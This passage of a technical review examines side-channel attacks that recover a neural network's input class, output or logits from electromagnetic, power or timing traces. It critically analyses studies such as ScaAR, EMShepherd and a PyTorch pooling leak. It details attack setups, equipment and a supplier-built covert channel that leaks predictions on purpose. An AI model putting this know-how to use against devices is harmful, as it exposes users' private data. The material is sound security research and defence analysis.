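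Those interruptions can delay part of the calculation, so the same step may appear at different times in different traces. On the FPGA, a delay of one clock cycle shifts the rest of the trace by 25 readings. A simple template would then fail, because it would compare each reading with the average for a different part of the calculation. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so it responds the same way to a pattern that appears 25 readings later. Position matters even less if the attack model also takes means and standard deviations over the whole trace, as the x-vector network does. Liu and colleagues did not align their traces before training or testing. However, deliberately shifting the test traces noticeably lowered the accuracy, so the model only partly tolerates such shifts.

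Alignment may still help a little. In their 2026 FPGA study, Liu and colleagues tested an attack model of the same type on raw traces and then on traces they had shifted to match one another. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 43.8%. With about 1,000 test traces, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 percentage points, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

### A similar device and labels

The attacker needs a set of labelled traces from a sufficiently similar device. Labels are easy to get when the attacker supplies the inputs. If the profiling device shows its output, the attacker can also label each trace with the victim network's prediction instead of the picture's true class. The attacker may not need to record new traces to recover a different attribute. For example, an attacker with traces of varied photographs could relabel them as "indoors" and "outdoors" and train a new attack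 model, although the electromagnetic field might not reveal that distinction.

It is hard to judge how similar the attacker's device must be to the target. Chari and colleagues required an identical device that the attacker could program, and considered this requirement the weakness of template attacks. Liu and colleagues require only a similar one, but in their 2026 study, changing the circuit was enough to defeat the attack model. They built the same network in four ways on the same FPGA board, using different components for storage and arithmetic. An attack model trained on one version was at most about 15% accurate on the others, where guessing would give 10%.

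The researchers call ScaAR implementation-agnostic, which is a fair description of the procedure, since they applied it to several networks and devices without studying the circuits. The trained attack model, however, is specific to the implementation whose traces it learned. The attacker therefore has to own a device with the same design as the target, but doesn't need to understand that design. For a mass-produced phone or camera, that may just mean buying the same model with the same software version.

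### Would a more advanced attack model do better?

Liu and colleagues also tried two attack models based on the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. One was GPAM, which comes from side-channel attacks on cryptography and handles misaligned traces well. They made the other, 1D-ViT, by adapting an image transformer to one-dimensional data. A transformer divides its input into pieces and calculates how much each piece should affect every other. It can therefore relate events at opposite ends of a trace, whereas a convolutional layer processes only a short stretch at a time.

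Neither transformer beat the simple convolutional network. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers are "data-hungry" and had too few profiling traces, and they expect more traces to help. This is plausible because a convolutional network is built to treat a pattern much the same way wherever it occurs, while a transformer has to learn more of this from examples, and 9,000 traces provide only about 900 per class. But the researchers gave no accuracies for the comparison and didn't repeat it with more traces, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

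An attacker with few traces can start with a network already trained on other data. In their attack on a language model, Alhalawani and colleagues turned each trace into a spectrogram, an image showing the strength of each frequency over time. This let them use existing vision models trained on images. They also had more data, with about 1,700 training traces for each of their 50 words.

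## How often does the attack name the right class?

On pictures from ten classes, where guessing is right about 10% of the time, ScaAR named the correct class for 45.6% to 96.3% of the test traces. The table lists every combination of device, network and image set for which Liu and colleagues give a result, along with the victim network's own accuracy. The last column converts the attack's accuracy into bits of information, as explained below.

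| Device | Victim network | Pictures | Attack's accuracy | Victim's own accuracy | Information about the class, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA (ZCU104) | MLP | MNIST | 45.6% | 84.2% | 0.6 bits |
| FPGA | MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.7% | 54.3% | 0.9 bits |
| FPGA | CNN3 | MNIST | 80.0% | 98.8% | 2.0 bits |
| FPGA | LeNet5 | MNIST | 74.5% | 86.4% | 1.7 bits |
| FPGA | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 | 64.5% | 58.1% | – |
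| FPGA | ResNet18 | MNIST | 92.8% | 90.8% | 2.7 bits |
| FPGA | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 94.1% | 2.5 bits |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 72.4% | 3.0 bits |

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) has five layers and no convolutions. CNN3 and LeNet5 are small convolutional networks, and ResNet18 is a much deeper one.

Even the worst result is more than four times the accuracy of guessing, which luck can't explain with about 1,000 test traces per row. Smaller differences between rows mean less, because chance alone gives each accuracy a margin of error of 1 to 3 percentage points, and retraining the attack model or recording new traces can shift it further. For example, Liu and colleagues report 80.0% for CNN3 in their main results but 84.4% for the same network and pictures in another experiment. Accuracy also depends on the circuit's design. It was only about 40% in Liu and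 colleagues' later study of designs made with FINN, an open-source tool.

The 10% baseline is least certain for ImageNet-10. Liu and colleagues say that the 13,000 pictures came from ImageNet's validation set. That set has only 50 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so they would have had to merge about 260 classes into ten groups. They don't give the group sizes. If one group were much larger than the others, an attacker could beat 10% by always guessing that group. The table therefore has no information figure for ImageNet-10.

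The attack still works with fewer traces. On LeNet5 with MNIST, it reached about 70% accuracy with 5,000 profiling traces, compared with 74.5% in the main results, which used 9,000 for training and tuning. At the speeds reported for the various networks, recording 5,000 traces would take between 1 and 15 hours.

### When the attack beats the victim

In four of the eight rows, the attack model named the right class for more pictures than the network it attacked did. The difference is 0.4 points for the MLP on CIFAR-10, well within the margin of error. It is 2 points for ResNet18 on MNIST, 6.4 for SqueezeNet and 23.9 for LeNet5 on the Raspberry Pi.

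An attack can name the right class more often than the victim network does, even if the experiment contains no error. Liu and colleagues trained the attack model to predict the picture's true class, not the victim's output. The victim's calculation starts from the pixels, so the early part of the trace may contain information about the picture that the network later discards or misuses. In effect, the attack model is a second image classifier that works from a distorted copy of the picture.

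This is easier when the victim network is inaccurate, and some were surprisingly inaccurate. The small digit classifier that Batina and colleagues copied in 2019 scored 98.16% on MNIST, while Liu and colleagues' much larger ResNet18 scored only 90.8%, which they don't explain. It may have lost accuracy when they converted its weights to less precise numbers for the FPGA. In that case, its layers might still have separated the digits fairly well even when its final answers were wrong.

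The same explanation is hard to believe for the Raspberry Pi. Even if the attack model was right about every picture that LeNet5 classified correctly, it must also have been right about 87% of the pictures that LeNet5 got wrong to reach 96.3%. It was trained on at most 9,000 traces, none of which covered the whole inference. Yet it did better than ResNet18, which was given the actual pictures and scored 94.1%.

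Alternatively, the 72.4% may belong to a different version of LeNet5. Liu and colleagues trained the FPGA and Raspberry Pi networks with different software tools, but they list only one accuracy for each network and image set. The Raspberry Pi version may therefore have had an accuracy above 72.4%. It would have had to be more accurate than ResNet18, though, which is unlikely because LeNet5 is a small, old design. That could have happened if it had been trained on the pictures used in the attack, because it might then have memorised their classes. Liu and colleagues do not say which pictures they trained it on.

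The traces may also differ for reasons unrelated to the pictures. The chip warms up, the probe shifts slightly and background programs start and stop, so traces recorded close together in time tend to be similar. If the researchers recorded the traces for all the dog pictures, then those for all the truck pictures, an attack model could learn to recognise the time of recording instead of the class. Splitting the traces at random into training and test sets would hide the problem, because the training set would contain traces recorded at nearly the same time as each test trace.

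Brain researchers have argued over the same issue. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends an experiment that used people's brain waves to classify what they were looking at. Critics had said the method worked only because the experiment showed the pictures in blocks, which let a classifier exploit slow changes in the signal. The defenders responded by testing their classifiers on recordings made between blocks, when people were looking at a blank screen. Accuracy was at or near chance, which they took as evidence that slow changes contributed very little.

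Liu and colleagues don't state the order in which they recorded their pictures. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test files mix the classes, so working through a file from start to finish would have avoided the problem. A simple control, like the blank screen, would be to run the Raspberry Pi on one fixed picture for a whole session and label each trace with the class that would have been due at that moment. If an attack model could still predict the labels, it would have to be using the time of recording.

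Two of their FPGA experiments give some evidence that the attack did not rely only on recording artifacts. In one, they recorded traces from an untrained CNN3 with random weights, and the attack failed to predict the digit. If slow drift had caused the success with the trained CNN3, it should have helped here too, provided they recorded the digits in the same order. In the other, they removed and remounted the measuring equipment before recording the test traces. Accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%, so the attack model had not merely learned features specific to one session.

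The attack's failure on the untrained network is also evidence against it relying on the pixels alone. An untrained network still multiplies every pixel by a weight, so its trace should still depend on the pixels. Training apparently made the differences between digits easier to detect. Liu and colleagues reported only that the attack could not predict the class on the untrained network, and the evidence would be stronger if they had given the accuracy.

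Both experiments used CNN3 and MNIST, and there was no similar check on the Raspberry Pi. The accuracy table also doesn't give results from both devices for any one network and image set. Liu and colleagues recorded LeNet5 processing CIFAR-10 pictures on the FPGA for their leakage test, but they give no attack accuracy for those traces. The 96.3% therefore remains unexplained, and the FPGA results are a better guide to what the attack can do. The 89.4% for ResNet18 is the most convincing of the high figures, because the pictures are varied and the attack was no more accurate than the victim network.

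### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much an attacker has learned, because being right half the time means much more with ten classes than with two. Information theory measures the attacker's progress in bits. Picking out one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. If the attack guesses wrongly with probability e, Fano's inequality gives the least information that the trace must contain about the class:

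information ≥ log₂ 10 − h(e) − e log₂ 9

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e). The two subtracted terms are the most uncertainty that could remain after the attacker has made a guess. The attacker doesn't know whether the guess is right, which is worth h(e) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, the true class could be any of the other nine, which is worth up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits.

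For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the attack was wrong 10.6% of the time, so

information ≥ 3.32 − 0.49 − 0.34 ≈ 2.5 bits

At most 0.82 bits of uncertainty remain, which is less than in a coin toss. With the MLP on the same pictures, accuracy was 54.7% and the trace contained at least 0.9 bits of information about the class, so the attacker could still be as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between five or six equally likely classes.

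These figures are minimums, for two reasons. A better attack model might extract more from the same traces. Fano's inequality also gives the figure for the worst case, in which the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. If an attacker can always narrow a picture down to two classes, such as cat and dog, but has to guess between them, the accuracy is 50%. The inequality then guarantees only 0.74 bits, although the attacker has gone from ten possibilities to two and gained 2.32 bits. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle.

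Liu and colleagues don't report which classes their attack mixed up, so readers can't tell how far their traces exceed the minimum.

### The victim's answer

An attacker may care more about the victim network's output than about the true class. For example, a chatbot's reply to a question about depression may reveal as much as the question. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack by labelling the FPGA traces with the victim's output instead of the true class and training the attack model to predict that output.

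| Victim network | Pictures | Accuracy for the true class | Accuracy for the victim's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MNIST | 45.6% | 44.9% |
| MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| CNN3 | MNIST | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| ResNet18 | MNIST | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 92.7% |

The figures are mostly close, as expected when the victim is usually right. In three rows the attack matched the victim's answer more often than the true class, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the traces leak more about the output than the input.

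The CNN3 row is weak evidence for this. CNN3 was right for 98.8% of pictures, so the same set of guesses would score within about 1.2 points whether it was compared with CNN3's answers or with the true classes. Most of the 3.5-point gap must come from differences between the two trained attack models or between the sets of traces. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 is better evidence because it was wrong for 5.9% of pictures, which could account for the whole 3.3-point gap.

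The MLP on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite pattern. It misclassified nearly half of the pictures, and the attack identified the true class 13.7 percentage points more often than it identified the class the MLP predicted. Perhaps the MLP's trace depends more on what the picture shows than on what the network predicts, or the MLP's mistakes may just be hard to predict. Recording the traces in an order that followed the true classes would also produce a gap in this direction, and the two reassuring experiments did not involve the MLP.

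### All ten scores

A classifier's logits, the scores it gives each class, contain more information than its final label because they show which classes came close and by how much. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Coqueret and Sentieys recovered all ten logits from the electromagnetic field of a microcontroller classifying MNIST digits.

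The attack targeted the softmax function in the last step of the network, as implemented in the open-source library NNOM. NNOM first searches for the highest logit by loading each one from memory and comparing it with the highest so far. Loading a number into the processor affects the electromagnetic field. Because the attack targets this step, the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture of the network that produced the logits.

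Each logit was an 8-bit number, so the attack model had to choose among 256 values instead of ten classes. A trained network gives most classes low scores, so the attack model would have had few examples of high scores to learn from. Coqueret and Sentieys therefore modified the softmax code on the profiling device so that every value was equally common. They recorded 1.9 million profiling traces, about 200 times as many as Liu and colleagues used for one victim network.

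The study tested three kinds of attack model. Templates recovered the logits about 66% of the time on average after combining 11 traces of the same input, but never recovered the tenth logit. Logistic regression, a simpler relative of a neural network, reached about 80% after 10 traces. A neural network with three hidden layers recovered all ten logits within five traces.

Needing five traces of the same input is a problem for an eavesdropper, who usually gets only one. Coqueret and Sentieys instead considered an attacker who supplies the inputs and can repeat them. This attacker wants to craft an adversarial input, a picture altered slightly so that the network mislabels it. Existing methods do this by repeatedly changing the picture a little and watching how the scores respond. They need the scores, which the attacker can recover with a probe even if the device shows only its final label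 or nothing at all. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 rounds per picture, so at five traces each, crafting one could take 50,000 traces.

The experiment added a signal marking the start and end of the softmax step, which made the attack easier. Coqueret and Sentieys argue that the step is easy to recognise in a trace without this signal. The attacker must also know which software library the device uses and have a copy of the device to profile.

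### Using the leak to catch altered pictures

Outside Batina's laboratory, Ding, Gongye and colleagues at Northeastern University found class-dependent traces two years before ScaAR (*EMShepherd*, 2023), although their aim was to defend networks.

Their system, EMShepherd, detects adversarial inputs. If someone alters a picture of a sandal so that a network labels it "trouser", the network's calculation should still differ from the one it performs for real trousers, and so should its electromagnetic field. A detector can compare the trace of that field with normal traces for trousers and detect the mismatch, even without access to the picture or the network's weights.

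The researchers ran the networks on an FPGA board with an accelerator from Xilinx, the company whose technology Liu and colleagues also tested. EMShepherd handles each trace in four steps:

1. It splits the trace into segments, which correspond to bursts of calculation in the accelerator.
2. It turns each segment into a spectrogram and keeps the 15 frequency bands around the accelerator's clock frequency of 150 MHz, where most of the signal is.
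3. A separate classifier for each segment gives a score to every class, and the system joins all the scores into one long list.
4. A second network compresses the list into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. There is one such network for each class, trained only on ordinary pictures that the victim had assigned to that class. If the rebuilt list differs too much from the original, the system reports an adversarial input.

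The third step is close to what ScaAR does. The first test used Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, and a LeNet-5 that classified 91.2% of them correctly. The attack identified the class with 70% accuracy from the best segment alone, but did no better than guessing from some others. On CIFAR-10, with a larger victim network, accuracy ranged from 27% to 49% across the segments for the five convolutional layers.

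These figures are lower than ScaAR's 89.4% for ResNet18, but they come from single segments, while ScaAR's attack model works on longer stretches of the trace. The oscilloscope took only a billion readings a second because the CIFAR-10 traces were long, and this may also have lowered accuracy. In the clothing test, accuracy for the first segment was 32% at that rate and 65% at twice the rate.

The classifiers' mistakes suggest that the traces depended on what the pictures showed. The classifiers had trouble telling shirts, coats and pullovers apart, and their internal representations of sandals, sneakers and ankle boots were close together. Slow drift in the equipment would not produce this pattern. If Ding and colleagues had recorded the classes in the dataset's numerical order, drift would have made consecutive classes look alike, but no two classes within either group are consecutive.

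Adversarial inputs can also make the network name a different class from the one a picture shows. In one plotted example, the scores from an altered picture's trace were closer to those of its original class than to those of the class the network named. This fits the MLP result on CIFAR-10, where the trace predicted the true class better than it predicted the victim network's answer, but it is only one picture, chosen for illustration.

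With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary clothing pictures, EMShepherd caught on average 91% of adversarial inputs made with one common method and 94% of those made with another. The best of four software detectors caught 86% and 82%. EMShepherd was nearly perfect for seven of the ten classes, but caught only about two thirds of the pictures altered to pass as shirts. It produced its result within 169 milliseconds of the end of the inference.

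A 10% false alarm rate would still be a problem in practice, because if one input in a hundred were adversarial, only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026), a more recent detector, measures power instead of the electromagnetic field. It compares a microcontroller's power trace with a baseline from ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need a trained classifier. In a preliminary experiment, single traces of an ordinary and an adversarial picture looked almost the same, and the difference became clear only after Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 traces of each kind. In the full evaluation, on two microcontrollers, three small networks and 318,400 inputs, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. Like EMShepherd, it also uses the network's output label, which an eavesdropper outside a locked phone would not have.

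## Which part of the computation gives the class away, and does the design matter?

A trace records many layers of calculation, and the class could leak from any of them. The first layers process the pixels, and the last ones produce the scores the network uses to pick its answer. Engineers need to know which layers leak to protect a device. This also affects how far a result from one device applies to another, because chips and software libraries carry out the same layer in different ways.

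### Signs of the first convolution

In the ScaAR study, Liu and colleagues looked for the leak in two ways, and both pointed to the victim network's first convolution. Their leakage test on LeNet5 traces crossed the threshold near that layer. They also examined their attack model with Grad-CAM, a method that shows which part of an input a neural network relied on for a prediction.

Grad-CAM uses the outputs of a convolutional layer, in this case one inside the attack model, where block k of the weights gives the output Aₖ(t) at position t of the trace. For each block, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score z of the predicted class would rise if the block's outputs rose slightly, averaged over all T positions:

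αₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ∂z/∂Aₖ(t)

It then adds up the blocks' outputs at each position, weighted by these values, and replaces negative totals with zero:

importance(t) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(t))

Suppose α is 0.5 for one block and −0.2 for another. At a position where their outputs are 4 and 1, the importance is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where the outputs are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, so the importance is set to 0. In a trace of CNN3 processing an MNIST digit, the important positions were mainly in the first convolution.

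The two results agree, but they come from different networks and different images, and the Grad-CAM map covers only one trace, which the attack model classified correctly. The map shows which parts of the trace influenced the attack model's prediction, but other parts may contain information about the class that the model didn't use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily verify which operation leaks because they don't know how the accelerator works internally.

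The first convolution multiplies raw pixels, so its current depends on simple properties such as how much of the picture is dark. A leak in this layer therefore needn't involve anything as specific as an object's shape. The leakage test compared aeroplanes (class 0 of CIFAR-10) with the other classes, and the large areas of plain sky in many aeroplane pictures might be enough to separate the averages.

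### The untrained network

The attack's failure on CNN3 with random weights complicates this account. Liu and colleagues concluded from it that the leak comes from the network's calculations, not from moving the picture around the chip. The AXI bus, which carries data between parts of the chip, was a plausible source because an earlier attack had targeted it. The bus carries the same pixels whether the weights are trained or random, so if it had been the source, the attack should have kept working.

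They also took the failure as evidence of a leak in the convolution. This is harder to accept if they mean the first convolution, which also receives the same pixels in both networks. A handwritten 1 usually has less ink than a 0, so the layer multiplies by zero more often for a 1, whatever the weights are. An attack model should be able to tell at least some 1s from 0s.

Other attacks on FPGAs also suggest that pixels affect a trace regardless of the particular weights. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an earlier attack that recovered input images from power traces without detailed knowledge of the network's parameters. Meyers, in *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, reports "weight-agnostic" recovery of images and audio from single traces. However, Meyers used voltage sensors inside the chip, which may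 pick up details that an external probe misses.

One way to reconcile the two findings is to suppose that training makes the first convolution leak more. A trained block of weights might respond strongly to horizontal strokes, for example, and so produce much more activity for a 7 than for a 1. With random weights, some blocks' outputs would rise while others fell, and these changes would partly cancel in the probe's combined measurement. This would explain a weaker leak, but not the absence of one.

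Alternatively, much of the leak may come from later layers. A trained network separates the digits more and more as the calculation proceeds, which would not be expected of a random one. Ding and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the trace segments for all five convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 network predicted the class better than chance. If so, the Grad-CAM map of one trace would be a poor guide to the rest.

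The attack could also have failed because the conversion to less precise numbers for the FPGA rounded most of the random network's outputs to zero. Its later layers would then have had little left to leak, and we would learn nothing from the experiment about learned features. The missing accuracy figure matters here too, because a fall to 20% and a fall to 10% would have different explanations.

A more informative experiment would test a network with a trained first layer and random later layers, and another with a random first layer and trained later layers. If the attack worked only with the trained first layer, Liu and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing. Training a separate attack model on each layer's traces would also help and would not require knowledge of the accelerator's design.

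### A branch in PyTorch's max pooling

Researchers can locate a leak more precisely when they have the source code. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) traced one to a few lines of PyTorch, a popular neural-network library. They measured only timing, on ordinary computers with Intel processors.

The leak was in max pooling, a step that shrinks a layer's output by sliding a small window across it and keeping only the largest value in each window. PyTorch's code went through the window one value at a time and stored the largest so far, along with its position. Whenever the next value was larger, the code replaced both, which took a little extra time.

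The number of replacements depends on the order of the values. In a window of nine values, falling order needs only one replacement, because the first value is the largest. Rising order needs nine. In random order, the second value has a 1/2 chance of being the largest so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on, so the average is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9 ≈ 2.8

A window full of zeros needs just one. ReLU produces zeros in different places for different pictures, so the total pooling time also depends on the picture.

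Shukla and colleagues tested a small convolutional network with two max-pooling layers. They timed many inferences per class, calculated each class's median time, and repeated this in several sessions. They counted two classes as distinguishable if the number of sessions in which the same class had the longer median time exceeded half the total by at least two.

| Pictures | Pairs of classes | Distinguishable on an Intel Xeon | Distinguishable on an Intel i7 |
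|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,950 | 4,767 | 4,273 |

This is a lenient rule. With 20 sessions, two classes with no real difference would pass it about half the time, so about 23 of the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs would count as distinguishable by chance alone. The actual results were far above that. Timing each layer separately showed that the difference came from the two max-pooling layers, whose timings distinguished 45 and 44 pairs. When the researchers replaced them with average pooling, which has no such branch, the pooling layers' timings distinguished fewer than half of the pairs.

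Results for the other layers looked close to chance. In a version of the network trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the training data, the convolutions distinguished 21 pairs on average, the activation functions 22 and the fully connected layers 19. The two max-pooling layers distinguished 44 and 40 pairs.

Shukla and colleagues also counted the replacements for one picture from each class, and found that classes with more replacements took longer. The leak largely disappeared when they rewrote the code to take constant time. This is much stronger evidence of where the leak arises than ScaAR's, because they changed the suspected operation itself. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the issue as valid in February 2022.

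It is less clear how much the time reveals about the class of a single picture. Shukla and colleagues trained an attack model that was right 99.35% of the time, but each guess used 100 pictures of the same class and the median of 500 timings for each picture. That is 50,000 inferences per guess, far more than an eavesdropper who gets one inference per picture would have.

The attack model may also have learned to recognise particular pictures. The researchers built about 1,000 sets of 100 pictures for each class, or 100,000 pictures per class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 per class, so they must have reused many of them. Two sets of pictures can have different median times even within the same class, so a useful control would have been to compare different sets of dog pictures with one another.

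A timing leak like this would also affect an electromagnetic trace, since a longer pooling step delays everything after it. But it might not occur on other devices. The Raspberry Pi in the ScaAR experiments ran TensorFlow Lite, a different library, and an FPGA circuit can compare all the values in a pooling window in a fixed number of clock cycles.

### The same network in different circuits

An FPGA lets researchers keep a network's weights fixed while changing the circuit that runs it. In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues did this with FINN, using the same model of board as in ScaAR. Their earlier tool, Vitis AI, runs networks on a general-purpose engine for multiplying matrices. FINN instead generates a circuit tailored to each network and lets the designer choose the components.

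The victim network stored each weight and each layer output in two bits, so each could take only four values. It classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. FINN chose the settings automatically for the earlier comparison of raw and aligned traces. Even the better result in that comparison, 43.8%, is less than half of the 89.4% that ScaAR achieved on the same pictures with ResNet18 and Vitis AI. But the two victim networks had different layers as well as different circuits, so the gap doesn't show that FINN's circuits are safer.

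The researchers then built the network with each combination of components. FPGAs are mostly made up of look-up tables, small general-purpose circuits that can do simple logic or store a few bits. They also have dedicated memory blocks and dedicated arithmetic blocks called DSPs.

| Arithmetic | Storage | Attack's accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables | Look-up tables | 34.6% | 1,531 |
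| Look-up tables | Memory blocks | 39.6% | 1,378 |
| DSPs | Look-up tables | 38.1% | 1,538 |
| DSPs | Memory blocks | 39.6% | 1,522 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the version made entirely of look-up tables leaks slightly less because look-up tables may use less power, and they call for more experiments to check this. The evidence is weak because, with about 1,000 test traces, a difference of 5 percentage points is only a little more than chance would explain.

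The 34.6% is also uncertain, because the accuracy was 39.2% for what seems to be the same circuit in the folding experiment described below. Both designs have exactly the same speed, 1,531.32 pictures per second. If they are the same circuit, repeating the measurement changed the accuracy nearly as much as changing the components did.

The probe's position might account for this. According to a caption in the study, the probe was at one spot for the version made of look-up tables and at another for the rest. According to the discussion of folding, however, it was at the same spot for the design with the 39.2% accuracy as for the rest. Until someone measures all four versions at both spots, there's no good reason to prefer one set of components over another for privacy.

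The number of bits made little visible difference either. The researchers ran leakage tests on two other versions of the network, both with one-bit weights. One had one-bit outputs and the other had two-bit outputs. The version with two-bit outputs took longer to run, but the leakage looked similar.

### Spreading the work over more clock cycles

Folding had a larger effect. If a layer needs 36,864 multiplications to produce its outputs at one position in the image, a circuit with that many multipliers could do them all in a single clock cycle. A more folded circuit with 512 multipliers would be smaller but slower, needing 72 cycles. In FINN, the designer sets the folding by choosing how many outputs a layer calculates at once and how many inputs it handles at once for each output.

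Liu and colleagues compared three levels of folding. The last column again comes from Fano's inequality.

| Folding | Attack's accuracy | Pictures per second | Probe position | Information about the class, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 | A | 0.7 bits |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 | A | 0.4 bits |
| High | 26.6% | 241 | B | 0.2 bits |

Accuracy nearly halved between the lowest and highest levels of folding, while the network became 13 times slower. The signal from the highly folded design was also weaker and noisier. The researchers could detect it only with the probe at position B, and the signals from the other two designs only at position A, so comparisons with the highly folded design mix the effects of folding and probe position.

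The highly folded design's trace may also have been incomplete. The design processes 241 pictures per second, so each picture takes about 4.1 milliseconds. According to the study, its traces generally had between 500,000 and 5 million readings. At 2.5 billion readings per second, 5 million readings cover only 2 milliseconds. If that limit applied here, the attack model received data from only about half of each inference.

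The comparison between low and medium folding is cleaner because the probe stayed at position A. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, while the speed roughly halved. But the drop in accuracy shows only that this attack model did worse. Folding makes traces longer, and longer traces may be harder to learn from with the same number of training examples.

Folding should help hide the class because it spreads the multiplications over more clock cycles. Suppose that 100 multiplications each draw slightly more current for pictures of dogs. If they happen in the same cycle, the differences add up to a signal 100 times as large as one multiplication's. If they happen in 100 separate cycles, the attacker has 100 small signals, each with its own noise, and combining them improves the signal-to-noise ratio over a single one by a factor of only √100 = 10. Folding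 therefore reduces Δ, the distance between classes relative to the noise, by a factor of ten.

But this assumes that all the differences have the same sign. If half of the multiplications drew more current for dogs and half drew less, the differences would cancel when the multiplications ran at the same time. Folding would then separate the multiplications in time and expose the differences to the attacker. Whether folding reduces a leak may therefore depend on the network and on how the tool divides the work.

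Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, likewise notes that folding strongly influences a circuit's switching activity and leakage, and that many studies overlook such details. Liu and colleagues tested one network at three levels of folding, so their results show that folding matters but not that more folding always helps.

### Moving an attack model to another design

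An attack model trained on one of the four circuits, which were built from different components, was of little use against the others. Accuracy was highest, at about 15%, when a model trained on one of the two designs that used look-up tables for arithmetic was tested on the other. With 1,000 test traces, that is too far above the 10% expected from guessing to be luck. The two designs used different components for storage, so this suggests that some of the leak comes from the arithmetic circuits they share.

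Each attack model learned patterns of voltage over time, and a different circuit changes both the shape and the timing of those patterns. The models could therefore fail on the other designs even if all the designs leak the same information about the picture. A model trained on traces from several designs at once might generalize better, but Liu and colleagues did not report trying this.

An attacker may be able to find out which design a device uses. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 traces from each of the four circuits, using random inputs, and trained a classifier to tell the circuits apart. It identified the correct circuit for every test trace. Meyers recovered the folding settings of FPGA networks from power measurements with 98% to 100% accuracy. An attacker with a collection of attack models could therefore identify the victim's circuit and choose the matching model.

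### Networks built to leak

All the leaks described so far are accidental. But many companies pay others to design or train their networks, and a dishonest supplier can deliberately make the leak much worse. This turns the side channel into a covert channel, a hidden way of sending information out of a device.

In *An Electromagnetic Covert Channel based on Neural Network Architecture*, Gu, Chen and colleagues built networks whose running time reveals the predicted class. They replaced an ordinary classifier with a series of smaller networks, each recognising one class, which run in turn until one gives a positive answer. If the networks checked for a dog, a cat and a horse in that order, and each check took 100 milliseconds, a run of 300 milliseconds would mean "horse".

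The researchers made the smaller networks from an ordinary trained classifier. For each class, they ran the classifier on pictures of that class and removed the parts whose output was mostly zero. They retrained what was left on equal numbers of pictures from that class and from all the others. The combined network took up less memory than the original, and its accuracy was about the same or better.

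| Data | Original network | Network built to leak |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 241 MB, 95.6% accurate | 134 MB, 95.8% accurate |
| CIFAR-10 | 241 MB, 82.6% accurate | 56 MB, 81.9% accurate |
| Ten spoken words | 241 MB, 69.0% accurate | 165 MB, 83.3% accurate |

An eavesdropper needs much simpler equipment to measure how long a network ran than to carry out ScaAR. A processor's power-supply circuit switches on and off about a million times a second, and its emissions change when the processor becomes busy. Gu and colleagues only had to detect when this change began and ended. They used a loop antenna and a radio receiver that costs about $25 and takes 2 million readings a second, compared with ScaAR's 2.5 billion.

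The researchers tested two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson AGX Xavier, with the antenna 25 centimetres away. The measured durations were wrong by at most 11 milliseconds, less than the gap between neighbouring classes. The eavesdropper identified the network's answer every time, whether the network ran on the main processor or the graphics processor. Beyond 70 centimetres, the researchers could no longer tell a busy processor from an idle one.

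The perfect score is for recovering the network's predictions, not the true classes. On CIFAR-10, about 18% of those predictions were wrong, so the eavesdropper received the wrong class in those cases. The design would also be hard to keep secret, because anyone who timed the network on known pictures would find that some classes always took longer than others.

A supplier can avoid that giveaway by changing only the weights, leaving the layers and the circuit the same. Besides rewarding correct answers, the training can reward weights that make the estimated power consumption similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Meyers reports that this kind of training made recovery of an FPGA network's answers more accurate by up to 33 percentage points. The measurements again came from voltage sensors on the chip, so they don't show how much the training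 would help an attacker using a probe outside it.

The result also makes the untrained CNN3 a little less puzzling. If a supplier can make an unchanged circuit leak more by choosing the weights, ordinary training might do the same by accident, since it also makes a network respond differently to different classes.

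## Would the attack work outside the laboratory?

Liu and colleagues ran the ScaAR experiments under conditions that an eavesdropper could rarely count on. The boards had no case and ran one inference at a time. The team slowed the Raspberry Pi's processor, used a signal from the board to start each recording, and profiled the same board they attacked. Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions, though often in attacks aimed at a secret other than an input's class.

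### A new session and a second device

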